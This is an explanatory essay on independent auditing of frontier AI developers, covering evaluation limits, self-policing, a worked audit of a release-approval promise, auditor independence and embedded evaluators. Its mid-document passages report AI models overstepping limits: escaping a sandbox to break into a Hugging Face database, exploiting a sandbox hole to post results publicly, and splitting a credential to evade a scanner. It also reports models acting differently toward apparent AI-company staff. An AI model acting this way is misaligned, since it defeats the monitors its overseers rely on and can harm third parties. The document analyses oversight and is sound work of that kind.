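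An auditor could follow a good procedure and still get a misleading result if the model adapts to its audience. In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be talking to. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field does not really know how to solve this.

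José Hernández-Orallo, a Cambridge researcher, told Transformer that the science of evaluation is "non-existent". Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that evaluating more complex AI systems is "a mess". Both still contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their criticism is compatible with that work, because an auditor who can't predict how a model will behave can still check whether a company guards its model weights or followed its release procedure. Tests can also support narrower conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

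For now, this objection applies to any audit that certifies a frontier model as safe, however independent the auditor, and to any government inspector who uses the same tests. An honest auditor can avoid the problem by giving a narrower opinion or none, just as a financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion on a company's accounts.

### Letting developers police themselves

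David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, is the best-known critic of outside assessment in the administration's circle. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he suggests that fears about AI are turning into a panic. Eastland reports that he has also dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" at the White House in September, while also endorsing independent auditors. His accord lets companies choose their own auditors and sets no penalty for failing to hire one, so the remaining dispute is mainly about whether audits should be mandatory.

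There is a reasonable case for leaving safety to developers. They know their systems better than anyone else, and they can replace an outdated test in days, whereas legislators may need years to amend a law. Manheim and colleagues, who support audits, agree that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. A developer would also lose customers and risk lawsuits after a serious accident.

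Compulsory audits could also protect large companies from competition, because a frontier developer can absorb the cost much more easily than a start-up. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Clark's concerns are sincere. But even sincere proposals can burden small competitors.

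Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they get an assessment only because the law requires it. He said assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

Legislators can answer some of these objections by exempting small developers and by requiring effective controls and independent testing without prescribing how to build a model. According to the National Law Review, such a requirement would probably go out of date more slowly than detailed technical rules. Farley and Lansang (2025) argue that compulsory audits by professionals under government oversight could hold developers to account without discouraging innovation. Any mandate would still involve some cost and box-ticking.

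A more basic weakness of self-policing, which Boeing again illustrates, is that a company can have reasons to play down a risk even when a disaster would hurt it. Boeing had strong reasons to avoid the crashes, which cost it more than $20 billion. But it had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave it a reason to play down MCAS. AI developers racing to release models face similar pressure, and people outside the company would bear much of the harm from a disaster. Manheim and colleagues also warn, in the 2025 version of their paper, that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing". Sacks's criticism of outside assessments doesn't help the case for self-policing, because developers rely on many of the same tests.

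## One safety claim checked by all three methods

The three methods are easiest to compare when applied to the same claim. Suppose a developer promises, "No model is used by staff or customers until its dangerous-capability tests are complete and a named officer has approved it." The developer and its figures are invented, but real companies have run into most of the problems in this example.

### What there is to check

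The promise raises five questions, which need different evidence.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Which models exist? | Training records and stored weights, including fine-tuned copies and research versions |
| Which of them did people use, and from when? | Access records from the servers that run the models |
| When did the tests end? | Dated results, and a list of the tests the developer was supposed to run |
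| Were the tests good enough? | Prompts, transcripts, scoring rules and the reasons for choosing them |
| Who approved each model, and when? | A signed entry naming the officer, the exact version and the evidence the officer saw |

It matters that the promise covers staff, because OpenAI disclosed two incidents within a week in July 2026 that both involved internal models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public never had these models. Developers also differ widely in how they treat internal use. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked companies whether outside safety tests finished before or after broad internal use. One answered before, another answered after, and a third said only that certain tests had finished before. One company reported no formal risk-management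 requirements for internal use.

The promise also needs a large exception, because staff have to run a model to test it. In one of OpenAI's two incidents, models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Because the exception covers testing, a developer could have the same accident without breaking the promise.

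### Thirty releases or all two hundred

Suppose the developer made 200 releases in two years, and four went into use without the officer's approval. A release here means making a new model version available to a group of users.

An auditor who has to read emails and interview people for each release may examine only a sample, say 30 chosen at random. That leaves 170 releases unexamined. The chance that any particular unapproved release is among the unexamined ones is 170 in 200. If it is, the chance that the next one is too is 169 in 199, and so on for all four. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

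1 − (170 × 169 × 168 × 167) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.48

So the auditor has a 48% chance of discovering that the promise is false, slightly worse than a coin toss.

Thirty is a realistic sample size. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large accounting firms and found that their usual settings for testing a company's controls gave samples of 22 to 59 items. Samples of those sizes from 200 releases would include at least one of the four between 37% and 76% of the time. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to examine 105 releases.

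Financial auditors accept small samples because they usually want to know whether a control works most of the time. Most of the firms that gave figures tolerated failure rates between 5% and 10%. In an example in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on sampling, an auditor who tolerates 5% and finds no failures among 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. Four failures in 200 is only 2%, so the developer's approval process could pass comfortably. But the developer promised that *no* model would go into use early, and one exception makes that false. A sample of 30 with no failures would only let the auditor say with 95% confidence that fewer than 18 of the 200 releases lacked approval.

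The exceptions may not be spread evenly either. A developer is more likely to skip a step for a valuable model with a tight deadline than for a minor update, so a sensible auditor would examine the riskiest releases as well as a random sample.

If the developer keeps a complete log, nobody has to sample. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, which covers audit evidence, gives automation as one reason to test every item. Here a program would compare three times for each release:

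| Release | Tests complete | Approved | First use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | March 3, 14:10 | March 3, 16:30 | March 4, 09:00 | In order |
| 58 | March 9, 11:00 | March 12, 10:00 | March 10, 08:15 | Used before approval |
| 59 | March 15, 17:40 | None recorded | March 16, 09:30 | No approval found |

The program would find all four unapproved releases in seconds. If the log is tamper-evident and someone outside the company holds its earlier hashes, the developer can't insert an approval for release 59 when the auditor arrives.

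Someone still has to investigate the results. The officer may have approved release 59 by phone and forgotten to log it, just as a payment without the required signature may still have been properly authorised. The auditor shouldn't rely on the officer's word alone, since the PCAOB does not accept answers from a company's staff as sufficient evidence by themselves. Under its sampling standard, auditors ordinarily count an item they cannot test as a failure, which keeps a company from improving its results by losing records.

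Even one request for documents can be an effective check. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* recounts an allegation that Altman told OpenAI's board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features in a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documentation and reportedly found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

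### A release that nobody logged

If nobody entered a 201st release in the log, neither the auditor's sample nor the program can find it, because both start from the log.

Financial auditors have the same problem with sales that a company left out of its books. The PCAOB tells them to start from a source that would include the missing items. For example, an auditor can pick shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the sales records. An auditor of an AI developer could start from the cloud provider's computing records and try to match every job to a model in the log.

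If these records showed a group of processors answering requests for three days, using weights whose hash matches nothing in the log, the auditor would know that something is missing but not what it is. It could be a safety test (which the promise allows), a renamed copy of an approved model, or the 201st release. To find out, the auditor would need to see who sent the requests and what they asked for.

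This comparison works only if the developer could not also edit the computing records, and it works best for large jobs. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for a level 3 audit, the auditor rules out undisclosed training runs only above an agreed size. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards takes far less computing power than training it from scratch, so it might fall below that size. A few employees trying a new model on a busy shared server might not stand out either. Brundage and colleagues also say that such accounting is technically hard, and that in less thorough audits the auditor will probably have to trust the company's figures. But if a company can't account for its own computing power, that is itself a finding, because it suggests that the company either doesn't know what its staff are doing or is hiding something.

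A release can also happen on another company's computers. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, cite reports in a letter to Altman that a new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine used GPT-4 in a test in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft denied this at first, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Outsiders learned of the test from a whistleblower, and a log that covered only OpenAI's servers could have missed it.

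### Whether the tests were good enough

The log shows that the tests for release 57 ended at 14:10 on March 3, but not whether they were excellent or just ten easy questions.

OpenAI had this kind of problem with one of the models in the July incidents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff had limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and that it misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. On one task, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. On another task, a scanner blocked the model because it detected an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. A log entry recording OpenAI's tests as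 complete could have been accurate without showing any of this behavior.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards. A program can confirm that the review lasted 24 hours, but it takes someone who understands both the model and the test to decide whether that was enough for a model that can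 work for much longer.

An auditor could ask whether the testers gave the model long tasks, removed its safeguards, tried hard to bring out its abilities, and decided in advance what result would be dangerous. Two competent auditors might reach different answers, and both might miss a danger nobody has thought to test for. Still, an auditor who asked why OpenAI was using tests designed for shorter tasks might have prompted better ones, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

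Readers therefore need to check what an auditor's opinion covers. If the auditor confirms that staff followed the approval process for release 57, that is useful evidence about that release, but it doesn't show whether the process would stop a dangerous model or whether staff followed it for the other 199 releases.

### Settling definitions and acting on breaches

The developer can make its promise easier to keep by changing what the words mean. If a difficult test is delaying a release, the developer could drop it from the required list and declare the tests complete. It could also say that a fine-tuned copy is not a new model.

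Companies and their critics already have disputes like this. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google first said the existing evaluations still applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that it had run more safety evaluations. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic's policy required it to publish an updated discussion of risk when it gave partners early access to Mythos Preview. That depends partly on whether early access for partners counts as releasing a model.

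An auditor can point out such an ambiguity and explain which reading the audit used, but if the developer dislikes that reading, it may be able to hire another auditor next time. Model Republic notes that no independent body exists to settle these disputes before a model is released. Such a body could define "complete" once for every developer. If it had legal powers like those of the EU's AI Office, it could also order the imaginary developer to hand over records that it refused to show the auditor.

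It could also act on the four unapproved releases. A finding has little effect if the people who receive it can ignore it. Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time, and the employees said nobody added safeguards. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped months later. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Executives could have responded the same way to an outside auditor's warning unless someone had the authority to stop the tests.

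The response also has to be proportionate to the breach. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows that Anthropic once disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval its policy allowed. If an independent body punished a slip like that as harshly as a deliberate attempt to avoid approval, companies would have a reason to disclose and record less. Auditors of company accounts make a similar distinction, and ordinarily have to reconsider more of an audit when someone broke a rule on purpose than when someone made a mistake.

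### Where the methods depend on one another

Suppose the auditor finds all four unapproved releases but, to keep the client, reports only "minor documentation issues". If the log survives, another auditor can run the same program on it and find the same four. Repeating the check is much weaker protection against a lenient judgment of the tests' quality, because a timid auditor can call almost any test reasonable and it is hard to prove otherwise. An overseer would have to read the auditor's working papers to detect the leniency.

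The independent body also depends on the other two methods. It can't punish a breach that nobody has found, and it needs expert auditors to tell it whether a test was weak. The log works only if someone makes the developer keep it and someone compares it with outside records. The table shows how these dependencies apply to six ways the check could fail.

| Failure | Outside auditor | Tamper-evident log | Independent body |
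|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error, such as a release one day before approval | Finds it if the sample includes it | An automatic check finds every logged case | Decides how serious it is, once someone reports it |
| Missing record | Can find it by comparing the log with computing records, given access to both | Cannot reveal it alone | Can order the company to produce other records, if the law allows |
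| Altered record | May notice a conflict with emails or interviews | Reveals later changes if an outsider holds an earlier hash, but not an entry that was false from the start | Can require outside witnesses and punish falsification |
| Weak test | Best placed to judge it, but may miss unknown dangers | Preserves the settings and results for the auditor to examine | Can set a minimum standard with expert help, and must keep it up to date |
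| Bribed or timid auditor | Needs a second auditor to repeat the work | Preserves the evidence for the second auditor | Can inspect the auditor's files and remove a bad auditor |
| Ignored finding | Can publish it if the contract allows | Can show who received it and when, if someone logged it | Can demand a correction or stop a release, if it has that power |

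## Whether an auditor can be independent of the company that pays or admits it

An auditor may go easy on a developer because it wants to be paid or given access again. Refusing payment removes only the first incentive. A non-profit that takes no money from developers still needs their permission to read internal documents and test unreleased models, and its staff's work and its reputation may depend on that access.

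A reader of Buck Shlegeris's notes on risk assessment compared the assessor to a child who alone knows a sibling's secrets and would lose the sibling's trust by telling their parents. Shlegeris agreed that this tension was concerning, but said that Redwood Research depends little on official relationships with developers, so losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Such an organisation has much less to lose by publishing a harsh finding than one that does all its work inside the companies.

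### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy trading company, used partnerships outside its balance sheet to hide debt and inflate its profits. It went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts and had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether Enron was too risky to keep as a client. They kept it, and an email about the meeting suggested that the fees could reach $100 million a year. A month later, Andersen removed Carl Bass, an accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, from Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

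Andersen staff shredded documents as the authorities began to investigate Enron, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and collapsed.

Brundage and colleagues blame failures like this on auditors who depend on a few large clients. Enron's fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered far more to the Houston office and to the partner in charge of the account. An AI auditor with many clients could have the same problem if the pay and promotions of the team examining one developer depended on keeping that developer happy.

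The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB, also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, and required the lead partner to hand over to a colleague after five years. But the audited company still pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) recounts that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms periodically. Congress did not adopt the idea, but the European Union later did, usually with a limit of ten years.

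The effect of these reforms is hard to measure because they applied to nearly every listed American company at about the same time. In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that there was only weak evidence that the act was responsible.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) makes a better comparison, between foreign audit firms that the PCAOB could inspect and those it could not. Some countries did not allow inspections, even of firms that audited companies listed in the United States. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Differences between the countries may explain part of this, but the result suggests that auditors work harder when someone may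 check them.

### The trial in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens in the Indian state of Gujarat when the audited company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Normally the factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases.

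This system already had safeguards. Auditors needed qualified staff, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for false reports. They could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Yet factories paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while taking all the required samples at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

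The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The researchers randomly assigned about half, 233, to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
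- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the factories under the old system. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with the true pollution in both groups. The table shows the results for particles in chimney gases. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

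| Share of readings just under the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found by the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%.

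In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported more pollution under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Factories also polluted less under the new system. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator usually threatened to close a factory or ordered its electricity cut off when it exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so for small violations, so more honest audits increased the risk of punishment most for the worst polluters.

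By a tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

The factories in the new system got all these changes as one package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so another change at the same time might have caused the jump.

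The researchers also expect the changes to depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. Repeated readings do little if factories can still choose an auditor known for leniency. Randomly assigned auditors can't do proper work if the fee is less than the cost of the measurements.

### How far the result applies to AI

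The trial shows that trained and certified auditors can report falsely on a large scale when their clients choose and pay them, and that the same auditors can report much more honestly when that arrangement changes. This is a good reason to distrust a system in which AI developers pick their own auditors. But it isn't evidence of how often AI auditors slant their findings now, because most current evaluators are non-profits with a mission, not firms selling audits below cost.

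The repeated readings are harder to adapt to AI audits. Two people who measure the same waste water with the same equipment should get similar numbers. An overseer of AI auditors could likewise rerun a sample of tests on a saved copy of a model, or recount the releases that lacked approval. But nobody can re-measure whether a test was demanding enough, or whether the remaining risk of sabotage is "very low". A bonus for accuracy could reward only the parts of the audit that someone can check this way, and auditors might neglect the rest.

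Random assignment is also harder in AI because only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth, whereas more than 30 audit firms worked in the Gujarat trial each year. These organisations also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex industries such as financial auditing, and these would make sense for AI too. An auditor with a fixed term of several years would have time to learn the company's systems and would not worry about being replaced after its first unfavourable report.

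The trial provides much less evidence about access. Gujarat's factories were legally required to undergo audits, and under the new system they could not refuse their assigned auditor. A frontier developer can usually refuse an evaluator, so evaluators paid from a central fund would be just as dependent on the developer's permission.

### Six ways to pay for an audit

The table compares the main sources of money for AI audits.

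| Who pays | Example | Main risk to independence |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Most audits of company accounts | The auditor wants the company to hire it again |
| A common pool | The central fund in Gujarat, though the researchers raised the money | Companies that contribute voluntarily can withdraw |
| A compulsory levy | The PCAOB's fee on listed companies and brokers | The industry lobbies whoever sets the fee and appoints the auditors |
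| Insurers | Underwriters Laboratories, a product tester that American insurers backed from 1894 | Insurers care mainly about losses they would have to cover |
| Philanthropy | METR | Donors may own shares in AI companies or have strong views on AI |
| The state | The UK AI Security Institute | Ministers may want to protect a company or punish it |

Credit ratings offer some evidence on how payment affects independence. Most rating agencies are paid by the companies they rate, but a few charge investors instead. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by one agency of each kind. The gap between the two ratings was wider when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

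Paying auditors from a common pool does little for their independence if developers still choose them, so someone else would need to assign them, as in Gujarat. A levy would be safer than voluntary contributions because an angry developer could not stop paying.

Insurers have a better reason than most to want an accurate audit, because they lose money if they sell cheap cover to a careless developer. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so its auditors may concentrate on smaller and more common harms.

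A state-run auditor does not depend on the company's money, and legislators can give it a right of entry. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared audit arrangements in nine cases, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, in *Public vs Private Bodies*. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves when the risks were severe, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require deep access to AI models, and that private auditors check governance and company security under public oversight.

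They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. Their study describes who does the auditing in each industry but does not measure which arrangements work best, so it is stronger evidence that public auditing is feasible than that it improves audits. They also note that an auditor appointed by the state may still have conflicts of interest, for example if it sells consulting to the same industry.

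### METR and the donors behind the evaluators

METR has not charged developers for its assessments and relies on donations. In 2024, it raised about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings together wealthy donors. But it accepts free model access, such as the $400,000 worth that OpenAI provided for the cyberattack investigation.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks donations create a less visible dependence on the industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced links between AI companies, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. He found that billionaires who had invested in AI companies also funded charities that supported the evaluators, and that people moved between all three. He asks how readers would feel about an oil industry watchdog with similar ties to BP and Shell.

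Bak-Coleman quotes a suitable test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

Bak-Coleman documents relationships but doesn't show that any evaluator softened a finding. METR's reviews have repeatedly criticised the companies' arguments, and donors worried about AI might prefer alarming results. But a donor with shares in Anthropic would still have a financial interest in what METR says about the company, so readers should be able to see who the large donors are and what they own. Several unrelated donors would be safer than one, since an evaluator could then keep operating if it lost any one of them.

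The prospect of a future job can affect an auditor's independence as much as donations can. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the forum's voluntary standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist includes a question about whether staff currently work for the company they are evaluating or a direct competitor, but none about whether they recently left one or hope to join one. During METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". METR disclosed this itself, in disclosures that Bak-Coleman links to, but the standard did not require it to take the evaluator off the work.

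Scientific journals are stricter about past interests. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. These would reduce the supply of qualified auditors, because so many of the people who understand frontier models have worked at the companies that make them. Barring people from the assessment while they are in job talks would exclude far fewer of them.

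### Accenture's paid role at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and is discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards yet for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

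Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture therefore has a reason, besides its fee for evaluating Anthropic, to want customers to trust Claude.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18, argued against this kind of arrangement. Its more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, said that embedded evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the developer, that no payment should depend on the findings, and that evaluators need funding they can count on even after an unflattering report. Some signatories lead or work for organisations that compete with Accenture for this work, but the condition about other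 business is much like the consulting ban Congress imposed after Enron.

The letter allows evaluators to accept some payment. Anthropic could satisfy it by paying a firm a fixed fee, guaranteed for several years, as long as the firm had no other significant business with Anthropic. But the joint business group does conflict with the letter. California's independence rules might also treat such a partnership as a disqualifying business interest if they applied to the work, but they do not take effect until 2029.

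Accenture has some advantages as an evaluator. It has a large staff and long experience of handling clients' confidential information, and it is so big that losing Anthropic as a client would hardly affect its total revenue. But Enron also accounted for only a small share of Andersen's revenue, so an auditor's size doesn't guarantee its independence. Accenture was Andersen's consulting arm until the two separated in 2000, before Enron's collapse. A reader of Accenture's reports on Anthropic would want to know whether the evaluators' managers are also responsible for selling Claude-based services, and whether the evaluators' bonuses depend on those sales.

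Similar questions apply to OpenAI's evaluators. On November 16, the company named four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The announcement included sections on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, so Goodfire may be examining a competitor of one of its shareholders. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the arrangement. Zvi Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

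The work may also be closer to consulting than to auditing. Goodfire will help debug training runs, and the "primary audience" for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That could make models safer, but Goodfire would be poorly placed to audit those runs later because it would be judging its own advice.

### Permission to enter and permission to publish

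A developer that gives an evaluator access can also influence what the evaluator publishes. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

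Both companies dispute this account, at least in part. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. But it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it seeks only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text, and that evaluators can say whether it made major redactions.

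New evaluators could be less frank because they need Anthropic's approval for their first reports and may expect more freedom once it trusts them. Reuters does not say whether the approval rule covers Accenture.

The companies worry most that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would stop staff embedded at one developer from also working at another. This would protect secrets, but it could make evaluators more dependent on the developer. A small non-profit whose best researchers can work at only one company at a time would have more to lose by offending it.

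Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, allows more independence on paper. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

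Even with good publication terms, an evaluator may worry about not being invited back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot prevent this, because no disclosure form will reveal that an evaluator softened its wording in the hope of returning. The open letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, but a company that does not renew an agreement can always give another reason. A developer could reduce the worry by committing to several assessments at the start and letting someone outside management, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, decide whether to end the relationship. The evaluator would still need permission, however, unless it had a legal right of entry.

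### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

An evaluator also depends on employees willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

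Korbak wrote on October 8 that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which Indian Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

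Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

The next day, OpenAI's research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what the employees had described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In their statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they did not specify the breach and said that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI also told NPR that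 the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. A company may have good legal reasons for not publishing the details of a dismissal, and it has to be able to punish a real leak. But its silence leaves other employees unsure what they may say to an evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, but employees could plausibly become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is entirely true.

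In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to state clearly how employees may work with them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, called those rules a key early test of whether OpenAI could repair the damage. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

In November OpenAI named METR as one of four evaluators, although Korbak and Balesni had feared that the company would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. The agreement lets METR set its own priorities while it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

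The rules for talking to employees are more restrictive. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. That may work well when an evaluator already knows whom to ask, but it is much less useful to an employee who has noticed a problem and doesn't want managers to know who reported it.

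## How much an outside auditor needs to see

An auditor with no ties to a developer can still endorse a false claim if the developer lets the auditor see too little. A developer can give outsiders access to a model, the organisation behind it, or both.

### Kinds of access and what they reveal

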